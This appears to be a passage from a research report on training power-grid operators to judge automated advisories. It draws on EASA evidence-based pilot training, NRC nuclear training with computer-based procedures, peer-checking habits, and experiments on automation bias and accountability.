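EASA recommends that instructors observe, record and classify performance before grading it. During the session, the instructor takes only short notes. Afterwards, the instructor matches the notes to behaviours and asks the pilots what they were thinking. A pilot who did not know that touching the control would cancel the level-off has a knowledge gap, while one who knew but never looked at the label has a monitoring problem and needs different training.

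The grade combines the outcome with how many of the relevant behaviours the pilot showed and how often.

| Grade | Outcome | How many behaviours | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (not competent) | Unsafe | Few or hardly any | Rarely |
| 2 | Not unsafe | Some | Occasionally |
| 3 | Safe | Many | Regularly |
| 4 | Safe | Most | Regularly |
| 5 | Enhanced safety and efficiency | All or almost all | Always |

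The invented pilot should get a 2 or a 3. The situation never became unsafe, which rules out a 1, and the missed mode change and the lost altitude are too serious for a 4 or 5. EASA's *EBT Manual* (2024) gives the same range, under the competency for procedures, to a crew that flies through its cleared altitude after selecting the wrong altitude. To get a 3, the pilot would need to have handled the rest of the session well, because the grade covers a whole phase of training rather than a single event.

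A pilot graded 1 in any competency may not return to unsupervised flying until extra simulator training raises that grade to at least 2. A pilot who repeatedly receives a 2 in the same competency is given individually designed training.

### What regulators require and advise

A European Union regulation of December 2020 created the legal basis for the full programme, and EASA's *Update of the AMC & GM to Subpart FC of Part-ORO* (2021) put it into practice. Airlines that adopt the programme must measure how well their instructors agree. They can use a different set of competencies or grading scale if they show that it is equivalent to EASA's. EASA has since revised its wider guidance in *AMC & GM to Part-ORO* (2022) and published *Oversight guidance for the transition to EBT Implementation (Baseline)* (2025).

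IATA estimates that pilots typically have the automation engaged for 90 to 95 per cent of the time, which leaves them little practice at flying by hand. It also summarises advice on manual flying from a 2013 EASA bulletin and a 2022 FAA advisory circular, AC 120-123. Both regulators encourage airlines to include manual flying in simulator training and to let pilots fly by hand on ordinary flights when conditions are suitable, for example when the workload is low. The FAA also wants airlines to have a clear policy on when pilots should use automation.

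This advice matters for reliance as well as for handling skills. IATA reports that a 2024 ICAO study listed reluctance to fly by hand among the consequences of depending on automation. Pilots who doubt their own flying have a reason to leave the autopilot engaged even when they suspect it is wrong. A grid operator who has gone years without working out a change in generation unaided could have the same reason to follow an advisory they doubt.

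### Whether the approach works

IATA attributes 63 of the 270 fatal accidents it counts between 2005 and 2025 to errors in manual handling or the use of the primary flight controls. Mistakes in setting the automation are also common. AvBuyer (2023) reported that an EASA group identified more than 100 problems in how crews and automation interact, including complacency and over-reliance.

It is much less clear whether evidence-based training reduces such errors. IATA's totals average roughly 16 fatal accidents a year before 2020 and seven a year since, and the rate per flight has also fallen. But aircraft and procedures changed over the same period, and Europe's full programme only became possible at the end of it. A convincing test would compare similar pilots trained under the old and new systems, but neither EASA nor IATA offers one in support of its recommendations. In the experiment described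 in the previous section, pilots who practised unpredictable failures did better in a later test. This supports one part of the approach, but the experiment did not test whether grading competencies helps.

#### Whether instructors agree

A grade means little if another instructor would have given a different one. EASA suggests having all instructors grade the same video and comparing their grades with an agreed answer sheet. It lists several suitable statistics for measuring agreement but sets no minimum level and reports no results.

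The choice of statistic matters because instructors tend to use only part of the scale. Airlines told EASA that most grades were between 3 and 4 and that 5 was rare, so EASA reworded the upper grades to spread them out. When nearly everyone gets the same grade, instructors will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, one of the measures EASA lists, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

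Suppose two instructors each give 80 of 100 pilots a 3 and the other 20 a 4, and they agree on 76 pilots. If each had assigned the same grades at random, they would still have agreed on about 68 (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). Kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, is therefore only (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.25.

#### Weaknesses in the grading

EASA has found that some instructors decide on a grade first and then look for behaviours to justify it. Others use the behaviours as a checklist, although EASA wants them to start from what they saw. Airlines must also check the accuracy of their grading every three years by recording how pilots perform on set exercises. Most of these are manoeuvres such as landing with one engine out, so they are a better check on grades for handling than on grades for automation.

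The scale is also flawed because EASA defines grade 3 as both adequate performance and the average. If every pilot at an airline became worse at monitoring, the average pilot could still get a 3.

Luck can also affect the grade. EASA tells instructors to base it, as far as possible, on what happened rather than what would have happened. This keeps them from speculating, but the invented pilot might have got a 1 for the same behaviour if another aircraft had been just below 6,000 feet.

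### An illustrative competency for grid operators

An illustrative competency might be called "managing advisories" and defined as calibrated reliance on a decision-support tool while keeping the grid secure. No regulator or utility has adopted it, and nobody has tested it.

| Observable behaviour | Good performance | Poor performance |
|---|---|---|
| Confirms that the tool is running on current data | Compares the tool's network model with the day's outage list and finds a line wrongly shown in service | Accepts "no overloads" from a tool whose data are 40 minutes old |
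| Matches the amount of checking to the stakes and the tool's record | Accepts a small routine change in fair weather, but checks a diagnosis after several lines trip in a storm | Checks every advisory and misses a falling voltage, or checks none |
| Compares the advice with independent evidence and says what it shows | Reads a line's flow from the meter, says that it contradicts the diagnosis and looks for another cause | Opens the right display but does not notice the contradiction |
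| States the expected effect of an action and watches for it | Predicts that a line's flow will fall, sees it rise and stops the change | Orders the change and turns to the next task |
| Keeps the grid secure without the tool | Tells colleagues that the tool has stalled and works out the next step from the meter readings | Waits for support staff to restart the tool |

Instructors should grade decisions here on the information available at the time, rather than copy EASA's emphasis on outcomes. The storm diagnoses of the hypothetical tool described earlier are right only 59 per cent of the time. If an instructor picks three of them at random, a trainee who accepts them all without checking has about a one-in-five chance of making no mistakes (0.59³ ≈ 0.21). Grading the decision would catch this trainee, and would be fairer to one who made a sensible check and was unlucky.

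The utility could check whether trainees with high grades follow fewer wrong advisories and reject fewer correct ones, using the two error rates described earlier. If neither rate is lower for these trainees, either the instructors are grading the wrong behaviours or they are misjudging them.

### How well it would transfer to the grid

**Crew structure** is the easiest difference to accommodate. Two pilots share one aircraft, and one of them mainly monitors the flight path and how the other manages it. Grid operators may work at separate desks on different tasks, and the person who spots a mistake may work for another company. In 2003, a neighbouring utility told FirstEnergy about the tripped line. A grid version of the competency therefore has to cover how operators respond to outsiders who contradict the tool. IATA suggests that instructors take a pilot's seat and make realistic errors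 for the trainee to catch. In a control room, the instructor could telephone the trainee in the role of a neighbouring utility.

Simulator time is a harder constraint. Four sessions a year give an airline instructor several chances to see each behaviour. A utility that can spare an operator for only one session might see some behaviours just once, which isn't enough to tell a habit from a lapse. It would do better to grade two or three behaviours properly than to give five unreliable grades. It also has to train the instructors, and EASA's guidance gives a minimum of 14 hours for an instructor course.

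**Standardised fleets** let airlines share much of their training material, because two airlines that fly the same type of aircraft can use the same mode logic, scenario and answer sheet. Utilities run different networks and often different software, so they could share the behaviours but would have to write most scenarios themselves. A utility with only three instructors would struggle to measure how closely their grades agree. It could ask instructors from neighbouring utilities to grade the same recorded sessions once they had learned how its tool works.

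The biggest obstacle for utilities is a lack of incident data. Aviation analysts can draw on decades of accident reports and on data from ordinary flights. Utilities have far fewer large failures to study, and a blackout report may not show how often operators followed bad advice on days when nothing went wrong. Utilities could still adopt the competency-based part of the method, but until they collect records of ordinary operations, they would have to choose scenarios largely by expert judgement.

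A utility could start by logging each advisory, the operator's response and whether the advice proved right. EASA asks airlines to restrict access to training data and not to use it to assign blame. A utility would need a similar agreement with its operators. Otherwise, they might follow the tool simply because a log of rejected advice could count against them.

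## How nuclear plants train operators for digital control rooms and computer-based procedures

Nuclear plant operators follow written procedures, and in some control rooms software guides them through the steps. A computer-based procedure reads plant data, checks whether each step's condition is met, and shows the crew the next step. If it gets a condition wrong, it can send the crew to the wrong part of the procedure. A crew that follows it there makes a commission error. US rules require plants to base training on an analysis of the job and to test operators every year, but they do not list this failure among the events crews must practise. In one simulator study, crews caught most of the software's mistakes, but in another they tended to believe them.

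### How the software works and goes wrong

After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the nuclear industry adopted emergency procedures that let crews restore cooling and other safety functions without first working out what had broken. A typical step tells the operator to check a pressure and, if it is too low, to start a pump or turn to another procedure. Some steps, such as watching a tank level, continue while the crew works on later ones. With paper procedures, a senior operator keeps track of the steps while colleagues at the control boards supply the readings.

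*Computer-Based Procedure Systems* (2000), which O'Hara and colleagues wrote for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes how software changes the way operators follow procedures. The simplest systems only display the text. More advanced ones collect the readings, evaluate the conditions, monitor steps that apply continuously, and select the next step or procedure. Some can also operate equipment.

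Some conditions are hard to turn into a calculation. Suppose the software counts a pressure as "decreasing" whenever it is lower than it was a minute ago. If a valve opens briefly and the pressure dips slightly before leveling off, the software sends the crew to the steps for a leak, even though an experienced operator would have called the pressure steady.

The software can also lack information. If a valve has no sensor, someone has to enter its position, and until they do, the software may treat equipment as available when it isn't. Data can arrive late too. In a simulator test in Taiwan, a supervisor ordered the same emergency system started twice because the screen had not yet registered the first order.

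Software that follows a procedure perfectly can still be wrong if the procedure does not suit the event. The NRC's review cites a 1994 study in which crews from two utilities faced simulated accidents too complicated to handle just by following the written steps. The crews worked out what was happening, and when a procedure seemed not to be achieving its goal, they changed their path through it. They could do this only because they knew what the procedure was meant to achieve.

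### Software compared with paper

The NRC's review describes three studies in enough detail to compare crews using software with crews using paper.

| Study | Participants | Result with software |
|---|---|---|
| Kuosheng plant, Taiwan (1990) | Two rounds, with six and 12 crews | Faster in 16 of 18 measured responses, with about half as many errors |
| Halden research reactor, Norway (1990) | 14 operators | Slower to find the right procedure, with no significant difference in errors |
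| North Carolina State University (1995) | 16 licensed operators in pairs | Slower to start responding to accidents; about a quarter as many errors in a coolant leak, but no significant difference in a steam generator tube rupture |

The error counts in Taiwan and North Carolina are a poor measure of calibrated reliance. The researchers counted any departure from a prescribed path as an error, so an operator who looked ahead to check where the procedure was going could be counted as making one. In Taiwan, the software defined the path, so a crew that followed it down a wrong path would have had no errors counted. The researchers also told the software's users to follow it word for word but gave no such instruction to the crews using paper procedures.

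The state of the simulated reactor is better evidence. In one simulated coolant leak in Taiwan, the water stayed below the top of the fuel for 92.5 seconds when crews used computer-based procedures and 325 seconds when they used paper ones. But the researchers reported such figures for only one scenario, and the crews had little experience with either kind of procedure. One paper crew that had studied the flowcharts beforehand responded about as fast as the crews using software, so some of the advantage might disappear with practice.

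### When the software misleads or fails

In the most encouraging study, Roth and O'Hara (1998) watched crews at a plant that was installing computer-based procedures, a new alarm system and new displays. The crews were using the systems for the first time on a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the whole control room. The software still had bugs and sometimes led them to the wrong place in a procedure. According to the NRC's review, the crews mostly noticed when the software's information was inappropriate and usually recovered quickly.

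The crews compared the software's conclusions with the alarms and the instruments on the control boards. They generally trusted its logic and did not reread it. An operator who checks a tool against its own displays may only see the same bad data again, but these crews had other sources to check. Board operators also had more time to watch the plant independently because the software had freed them from supplying readings.

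Blackman and Nelson's 1988 evaluation of procedures for an emergency cooling system had less favorable results. Operators tended to believe the software even when it was wrong. When it also chose the procedure for them, they reported thinking less and acting as "switch-turners". They kept trying to carry out its recommendations even when equipment failures made that impossible.

It is unclear why the two groups behaved so differently. Roth and O'Hara's crews had learned the paper procedures first, which taught them the goals behind the steps, and the researchers doubted that crews trained only on software would do as well. The events were also relatively simple. The NRC's review does not give the number of crews in either study, and neither study compared training methods, so the idea that starting with paper helps remains a plausible guess.

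Experience with the French N4 reactors at Chooz and Civaux suggests that crews may find it hard to overrule procedure software even when they have doubts. In these reactors' computerised control rooms, software presents all procedures, including those for emergencies. In an early design, operators answered yes or no at each step, and the software marked any answer that differed from its own. This caught small slips, but crews easily lost track of the overall event. They also found it hard to disagree with the software, especially when its instructions were detailed. If they overruled it, its later advice became harder to interpret because it was now based on a different understanding of the plant from theirs. The designers later fixed these problems.

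A study of airline pilots found a similar pattern. As electronic checklists became more automated, crews discussed fewer pieces of information. Pilots using electronic checklists relied on the display instead of checking the engine, and they were more likely to shut down an engine unnecessarily than pilots using paper checklists.

There is even less research on complete failures of the software. Roth and O'Hara's crews switched to paper without difficulty, but each failure was simple and came early in the procedure. In *Computerization of Nuclear Power Plant Emergency Operating Procedures*, O'Hara, Higgins and Stubler concluded that there was too little research on some aspects of these systems to support guidance. One open question in the NRC's review is how well crews cope when the software fails well into an event, with several procedures open and many standing steps to monitor.

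### The rules that govern training

The NRC's *Part 55—Operators' Licenses* defines a systematic approach to training (SAT) by five elements:

1. Analyse the jobs systematically.
2. Derive learning objectives from that analysis, stating what people should be able to do after training.
3. Design and deliver training based on the objectives.
4. Test during training whether trainees have mastered them.
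5. Evaluate and revise the training according to how trained people perform on the job.

If a plant installs computer-based procedures, its job analysis should show that a senior operator now has to judge whether the software has chosen the right step. One training objective could be to notice a wrong choice, name the reading that contradicts it and return to the correct step. Instructors could teach this with a stuck level sensor and test it with a different faulty sensor. If crews later followed a wrong step in the real control room, the plant would have to revise the exercise.

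Operators also need a licence, which applies only to the plant named on it. To keep it, they must complete a retraining programme at least every 24 months, pass a written examination, and pass an operating test every year. The examination can cover the failure modes of control and safety systems and, for senior operators, how to assess the plant and select the right procedure.

The plant may give the operating test on a plant-referenced simulator, which copies the systems and consoles of a particular control room and lets crews use that control room's actual procedures. The simulator must respond to the operator and to accidents as the plant is expected to. The plant must test the simulator throughout its life and correct any discrepancies.

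Part 55 lists 27 manoeuvres and malfunctions for retraining. They include a failed nuclear instrument and a faulty automatic control system that affects the reactor's power, but not a loss of displays or a misleading computer-based procedure. The NRC may instead approve a programme based on a systems approach to training (SAT). Either way, whether operators practise with failed procedure software depends largely on the plant's own analysis of its training needs.

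NRC's *Training and qualification of nuclear power plant personnel* applies a systems approach to training to nine job categories, including shift supervisors and instrument technicians. Plants must revise this training when equipment or procedures change. It makes sense to include the technicians because the software depends on sensors they maintain. Training only the operators would not be enough, as at FirstEnergy in 2003, where support staff also needed training.

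The NRC is still updating how it reviews such programmes, and in July 2026 it published a draft revision of its *Training Review Criteria and Procedures*, which guides its own staff and creates no new requirements. For today's large reactors, the NRC accepts accreditation by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, but the institute has not yet developed an accreditation programme for advanced reactors. The federal rule *Training and qualification of commercial nuclear personnel* (eCFR) requires training for advanced reactors licensed under the newer Part 53 to be based on SAT as well.

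### What crews should learn about digital failures

The NRC's *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model (NUREG-0711)*, last revised in 2012, gives the most specific advice on training content. It covers the design of control rooms, procedures and training together. Its training criteria are only informational, because NRC staff review training programmes under a separate plan. These criteria show what the regulator considers good practice, but not what any one plant teaches.

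According to the NRC, training for degraded conditions should help operators to:

- understand how and why instruments and control systems fail
- know how a degraded display affects their own tasks
- monitor the instrumentation so that they notice a failure
- take actions to recover or compensate
- move smoothly to backup systems
- understand how each person's role changes

#### Bad sensors and missing displays

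An example in NUREG-0711 shows why operators need to understand the plant as well as the screen. A tube in a steam generator breaks, and water from the reactor side leaks into the steam side. The main sign is radiation on the steam side, but the radiation monitors there have failed. The only other signs are slight changes in pressure and level, which could have other causes. The crew can treat the symptoms by following procedures, but to identify the broken tube it has to reason from how the plant works and which failures could produce the same readings.

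The NRC gives this as an example of a scenario for testing a new control room design. It also wants scenarios in which operators lose alarms, displays, controls and computer-based procedures. An instructor could use the same cases in training. A frozen display deserves its own exercise, because it looks normal. The NRC's earlier review mentions two incidents in which a plant's alarm system locked up (as FirstEnergy's did in 2003) and staff discovered it only by comparing the system's data with other sources.

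#### Moving to paper

When the software fails, the crew has to find its place in the paper procedure and take over every task the software was doing. For example, a crew might have two procedures open and three standing steps in force, one of them to switch water tanks when a level falls too low. The crew may find the right page within a minute but forget to check the tank level, because the software had been monitoring it. An instructor who grades only how quickly the crew finds the page will miss this mistake, which is more dangerous than finding the page slowly.

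A better drill stops the software midway through an event and has the crew state which procedures are open, which steps are complete and what the crew now has to watch. The crew should also practise going back to the software, which may have no record of what they did on paper. The NRC's review advises designers to make the paper and computer procedures similar, which would make switching in either direction easier to learn.

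#### A procedure that does not fit

NUREG-0711 says operators should learn to interpret the symptoms of a failing procedure as well as those of failing equipment. One symptom is that the crew completes the steps but the safety function does not recover. Another is a step that assumes a pump is running when it is not. Blackman and Nelson recommended that operators learn how the software makes its decisions, question steps that conflict with the overall goal, and practise taking over. None of the studies in the NRC's review tested whether such training works. The Berlin experiments are a reason to give trainees a wrong step in practice as well as warn them about it.

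### What utilities could adopt

A utility could adopt most of this content without a licensing system like the NRC's. The six abilities apply to grid tools with few changes. An instructor could also divide the work as Roth and O'Hara's crews did, with one operator using the tool while another watches the meter readings, if enough people are on shift.

Backup training would need to cover more for grid operators than for nuclear crews. A nuclear crew that loses its software can still follow the procedure on paper. If a machine-learning tool that recommends changes in generation fails, the grid operator has no paper copy of its next recommendation and has to work out what to change. Grid operators therefore need regular practice at making these decisions without the tool, as well as at switching away from it.

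Grading would also be harder. Experts have usually worked out the correct action in a nuclear procedure beforehand, but any of several changes in generation might relieve the same overload, so instructors would have to simulate each trainee's choice.

Under the nuclear licensing system, the NRC can require an operator who fails the annual test to complete more training before returning to licensed duties. A utility could introduce a similar test, but it would have to enforce the test itself and decide in advance what happens to operators who fail and who covers their shifts.

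The simulator may be the largest expense. A plant's layout stays much the same between modifications, while a grid's lines go in and out of service every day. To match the realism of nuclear training, a utility would have to run the current version of its tool on simulated data from its own network. If it cannot, instructors could use recorded screens to teach operators to recognise bad advice, but operators could not practise taking over from a failed tool under time pressure.

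Part 55 sets no number of training hours, but its two-year cycle and annual tests require plants to employ enough operators to release some for training. A utility with few spare operators might fit only one new exercise into an existing simulator session. In that exercise, the tool should probably fail halfway through a storm, after the operator has accepted several good recommendations, because crews have had little practice with late failures and must take back the most work from the tool when they happen.

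## Checking habits from nuclear plants applied to automated advice

Nuclear plants also teach their staff habits, which the industry calls human performance tools, for catching everyday mistakes such as closing the valve next to the right one. Most of these tools help people carry out a plan correctly, but when an advisory is wrong, the plan itself is wrong. Grid operators can still use the tools to catch wrong advice if the checker uses information that does not come from the software. A second person who reads the same screen adds little. In the main experiment on this question, pairs were about as likely as individuals to follow wrong advice.

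### The habits and their use on the grid

The US Department of Energy's *Human Performance Improvement Handbook* (2009) is a reference work on human performance for people in the department's community. The department still listed the 2009 edition as current in April 2026. Seven habits matter most for automated advice:

- **Self-checking.** The operator pauses before acting, confirms that this is the right device, says what should happen, acts, and checks whether it did.
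- **Peer-checking.** A second person reviews an action before the operator takes it and can stop it.
- **Independent verification.** Someone working separately confirms the state of the equipment afterwards.
- **Questioning attitude.** The operator looks for signs that the situation is not what it seems.
- **Validating assumptions.** The operator lists what must be true for the plan to work and checks each item against a source.
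- **Stopping when unsure.** The operator holds the work in a safe state and gets help.
- **Three-part communication.** One person gives an instruction, the other repeats it, and the first confirms or corrects it.

Grid control rooms already use some of the checking habits taught in nuclear plants. NERC's communication standard, COM-002-4, requires utilities to have protocols under which operators repeat and confirm spoken operating instructions. Utilities also commonly have a second operator review the written switching steps for a planned outage, which is a form of peer-checking. But a person usually wrote those steps, and a utility may not apply the same review to a recommendation that software produces in real time. It is harder to tell how widely operators question, validate and stop, because these habits leave little record. In 2003, FirstEnergy's operators did too little of all three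 when phone calls from a neighbouring utility contradicted their screens.

### One recommendation, step by step

Suppose a tool reports that line A is carrying 108 per cent of its limit. It recommends opening line B, which feeds power into A, so that the power takes other routes. It predicts that A will fall to 90 per cent and that no other line will exceed 85 per cent.

1. **Questioning attitude.** The overload may not be real, because a faulty meter at one end of line A could have produced it. The operator reads the meter at the other end, which should show nearly the same flow. If a neighbouring utility owns that end, the operator can phone and ask. The flow on the tool's own display does not count as a second reading.
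2. **Validating assumptions.** The advice depends on which lines are in service and on the correct limit for line A. The operator compares the tool's network model with the day's outage list, the field crews' reports and the engineers' record of line limits. This step might have caught the out-of-date model that misled the Midwest ISO in 2003.
3. **Validating the prediction.** The operator looks for an engineering study of the same switching, or simulates it on a model corrected against the outage list. The result should also show whether the grid could survive the loss of another line once B is open. The control room's contingency analysis may draw on the same state estimator as the tool, in which case it can repeat the tool's mistake.
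4. **Peer-checking.** The operator tells a colleague about the overload but not about the recommendation, and asks what the colleague would do and what opening B would change. The colleague works from the meters and the outage list.
5. **Stopping when unsure.** Suppose the meter at the far end of line A shows only 94 per cent. The operator holds the switching and calls the reliability coordinator, which has its own model and a wider view. Waiting has risks too, because an overloaded line heats up and sags. The utility should decide beforehand how long operators may wait and what they should do if time runs out, such as reducing output at a plant that loads the line.
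6. **Three-part communication and self-checking.** If the evidence supports the advice, the operator orders a substation worker to open B and listens to the worker repeat the order. An operator who opens the breaker remotely first compares its label with the written step. These habits prevent someone from opening the wrong line. They provide no information about whether opening B is wise, and two people can relay a bad recommendation perfectly.
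7. **Independent verification.** A colleague reads the current at both ends of B, or asks the worker what position the breaker is in, without mentioning the expected answer. The operator watches the meters on line A. If its flow rises, the prediction was wrong, and the operator has to work out quickly whether it is safe to close B again.

The first four steps are the most likely to catch wrong advice before it does harm. They also take the most time, so they are worth doing only where the expected loss from an error outweighs the time spent checking.

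### What a second person adds

Suppose each operator misses 20 per cent of wrong advisories, and an objection from either of two operators is enough to stop one. If they check independently, both miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent. If the second operator simply copies the first half the time, more get through:

share that gets through = c × m + (1 − c) × m²

Here m is the share each person misses, and c is how often the second person copies the first. If m is 0.2 and c is 0.5, the share both miss is 0.10 + 0.02, or 12 per cent. The second person still helps, but copying removes half of the possible benefit.

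Two checkers can lose independence even if neither copies the other, because they read the same screen. Suppose that ten of every 100 wrong advisories leave no trace on that screen, perhaps because the network model behind every display is out of date. Each person misses those ten, plus one in nine of the other 90. About 11 get past both people, including the ten that the second person can't catch however hard they try. Pairs can also become less careful because each member counts on the other.

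| Second person | Wrong advisories that get through, per 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| Checks independently | 4 |
| Checks separately, but ten errors are invisible on the shared screen | 11 |
| Copies the first person half the time | 12 |
| Copies half the time, and each person now misses 30 per cent | 19.5 |

In the last case, the utility pays for two people and gets almost the same protection as from one.

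A second person can also object to good advice. If each person independently objects to 1 per cent of correct advisories, the pair will stop almost 2 per cent of them. This is tolerable if an objection leads to another look at the meters, but not if it automatically means rejecting the advice.

### Crews compared with individuals

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs on a computer task that imitated flying. Participants kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, and pressed buttons when they passed points on a map or when gauges entered a red zone. An automated aid announced these events and gave instructions for responding. It missed six events and gave six wrong instructions. The experimenters had told participants that the aid could make both kinds of error, but that the map and gauges were always right.

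In each pair, one student did the tracking and pressed the buttons. The other helped monitor the screen while working through multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. Across all groups, participants averaged 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors, each out of a possible six. Having a partner had no significant effect on either. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) appears to report the same experiment, so the two publications count as one piece of evidence.

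Skitka does not give separate averages for pairs and individuals. A small benefit of pairing could have gone undetected, but the large benefit expected from independent checking would have been hard to miss. Participants followed 54 per cent of the wrong instructions. If two people with that error rate had checked independently, both would have missed only about 29 per cent, or fewer than two of the six wrong instructions. The partners evidently did not work as independent checks. Some may have been absorbed in the multiplication, and others may have noticed an error too late to stop the button press.

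The evidence from professionals is less useful for this comparison. Mosier and colleagues ran a parallel experiment with pilots at NASA Ames, published in 2001. Skitka reports that automation bias remained a problem in these two-person crews, but no pilots worked alone, so the experiment cannot show how much a second pilot helps. Asiana flight 214 does show that qualified people can share an oversight, since none of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the word HOLD.

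#### Why partners check less

Social loafing is the tendency to make less effort in a group than alone. Skitka cites a 1989 study of people detecting brief flashes on a screen, in which those in groups of three made more than twice as many errors as those working alone.

The same thing happens when people monitor automation. In *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, participants who were told that a crewmate would monitor in parallel cross-checked the automation significantly less than others. They were also more likely to miss its unexpected failures. In another experiment, the total number of checks made by two partners did not differ significantly from the number made by one person working alone.

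#### A colleague who has not seen the advice

Another of Skitka's experiments suggests a better use for the second person. Of 80 students, some did a task with the automated aid and the rest did the same task without it. On the six events that the aid failed to announce, students with the aid missed an average of 2.44, and students without it missed 0.18. But students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 for the others.

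A control room could try to get both benefits by dividing the work as Roth and O'Hara's nuclear crews did, but keeping the tool's advice from the colleague who watches the meters. Skitka did not test pairs in which only one person had an aid. The students without an aid knew that nobody else would spot an event, but the colleague in a control room might relax, knowing that the first operator had a tool. Certified operators may also be more willing than students to challenge a partner, or less willing if the partner is their senior.

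### Whether the habits reduce errors

The evidence that these habits reduce errors in real control rooms is weak. A plant's safety record cannot show whether the habits helped, because plants that adopted them also changed their equipment, procedures and training. A good test would be to teach the habits to some crews but not to other, similar crews, then give them all the same wrong advice.

Skitka's comparison of one- and two-person crews included a simple version of this test. Participants who learned only that they could verify the aid's instructions followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong ones. Those who learned that they must verify every instruction followed 3.31, which was not a significant improvement. A third group, which also learned about omission and commission errors and how to prevent them, followed 2.59. None of this training reduced omission errors.

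Explaining the error therefore worked better than ordering people to check, though participants who received the explanation still followed 43 per cent of the wrong instructions. They performed the task soon after the training, so the result does not show whether the benefit lasts for months.

The habits probably work best against the slips they were meant to prevent. Repeating an order gives both people a chance to notice that one said "line 14" and the other heard "line 40". The case for using the habits on automated advice rests mostly on the reasoning that independent information can reveal errors, and on experiments in which people who looked at more of the relevant readings caught more errors. Even people who check thoroughly can still miss an error if they look at a reading without taking it in.

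### When checking becomes a ritual

Critics of checking rules object that people under pressure sign off on checks without doing them, so a form can carry the signatures of an operator and a colleague when neither has looked at a meter. Skitka's results give this objection some support. Half of the participants saw the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid, and it made no difference to their errors. A prompt that always appears gives people no reason to look harder at any particular case.

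A second check can also become a ritual because so few errors reach it. Suppose a tool is right 97 per cent of the time and the first operator catches 80 per cent of its errors. Of 1,000 advisories, 30 are wrong and six of those reach the second operator. A second operator who approved everything without looking would be right more than 99 per cent of the time and would rarely see evidence that looking is worthwhile.

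Workload adds to the problem. If a peer-check takes two people three minutes, checking 100 advisories takes each of them five hours of a 12-hour shift. In a storm they will skip some checks or do them badly, when errors are most likely. A rule that requires fewer checks is easier to follow, so the utility could reserve the full set of steps for switching that might start a cascade.

Laboratory studies may understate how much checking declines. In a study described by The Psychologist, Cymek and colleagues had 42 students look for defects in pictures of circuit boards to test whether people make less effort when they work with a robot. Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks* reports that the researchers expect a much greater loss of motivation in long, routine shifts with little feedback. They did not measure this, but noted that laboratory participants know someone is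 watching them.

A utility can make it harder to record a check that wasn't properly done by requiring a reading and its source, such as "line A, far-end meter, 94 per cent", instead of a signature. The second checker should write down a reading before seeing the first checker's. Nobody can fill in this form honestly without looking at something, but a tired operator could still copy the number or fail to consider what it means.

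Instructors can also measure how independent the second check is by giving operators wrong advisories on the simulator, first when they work alone and then when they work in pairs. If operators miss 20 per cent of the errors alone and pairs miss 12 per cent, the formula above suggests that the second person is copying half the time. Errors that nobody can see on the shared screen would produce a similar figure, so the instructor should also ask each person which sources they used. A reliable estimate would need results pooled over many sessions.

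Asking people individually what they checked may improve their checking. In *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, some participants with a crewmate expected the researchers to track each person's monitoring and report it back to them, and this reduced the loafing. If a control room records only whether the pair completed its check, neither operator has that incentive.

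## Making operators answerable for decisions they take with automated advice

An operator who expects to have to justify a decision to someone else has a reason to check an advisory before acting on it. Psychologists call this expectation accountability. It differs from responsibility, which is the duty to do the job. An operator responsible for the grid all night may be accountable only for the decisions a supervisor asks about. In experiments, students who were accountable for their accuracy made fewer errors with an automated aid, but telling airline pilots that they were accountable had no significant effect. Some forms of accountability can make decisions worse.

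### When expecting questions improves a decision

Lerner and Tetlock reviewed the psychological research on accountability in 1999. *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019) reports that they found accountability usually helped most when people learned of it before deciding and did not know their audience's views.

If operators know that the supervisor reviewing their decisions likes a new tool, the easiest way to satisfy the supervisor is to accept the tool's advice. If they know the supervisor is sceptical, the easiest way is to reject it, and they can do either without looking at the meters. Operators who don't know what the supervisor thinks have to prepare for questions from both sides, so they have to look for evidence against their own first choice.

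In *Social and cognitive strategies for coping with accountability* (1989), Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger tested a model that predicts three responses:

| Situation | Predicted response |
|---|---|
| People know the audience's views and have not committed themselves | They move towards those views |
| People do not know the audience's views and have not committed themselves | They think flexibly and criticise their own reasoning in advance |
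| People have already committed themselves | They put their effort into defending their position |

In *Do the Right Thing*, staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about advertising copy. Accountability sometimes led them to emphasise information that was acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than what was most accurate.

Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. For accountability to help, people have to be unaware of the audience's views, respect the audience and feel no pressure to defend what they have already said or done. Lerner and Tetlock (2003) described when accountability reduces bias, has no effect or makes it worse. It can do harm by making people take irrelevant details into account. An operator might then delay relieving an overload because of a harmless reading elsewhere.

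### Students and an imperfect aid

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick used the simulated flight task from the previous section to test how accountability affects people's use of automated advice in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000).

Skitka's comparison of students with and without the aid shows why people might need a reason to check the aid's instructions. Those with the aid underestimated its accuracy, judging about 82 per cent of its instructions correct when 94 per cent were, but this did not make them check it. They followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

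In the accountability experiment, students who had to answer for either their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors than students who were not accountable. Students who had to answer for their tracking or their response speed did not show the same benefit. This makes sense, because someone can respond quickly by following a wrong instruction. A utility that holds operators accountable only for how fast they clear alarms should not expect them to check advisories more carefully.

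The researchers attributed omission errors to lapses in vigilance, and commission errors partly to people not considering other information and partly to their believing that the aid's judgement was better. Expecting an interview gives people a reason to look at the gauges, but it is less clear why it would change their view of the aid.

By 2019, Wilkins had found only one other published experiment on accountability and automation. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students searched for targets in simulated combat with an aid that was either 60 or 80 per cent reliable. Wilkins cites both experiments as evidence that accountability reduces omission and commission errors.

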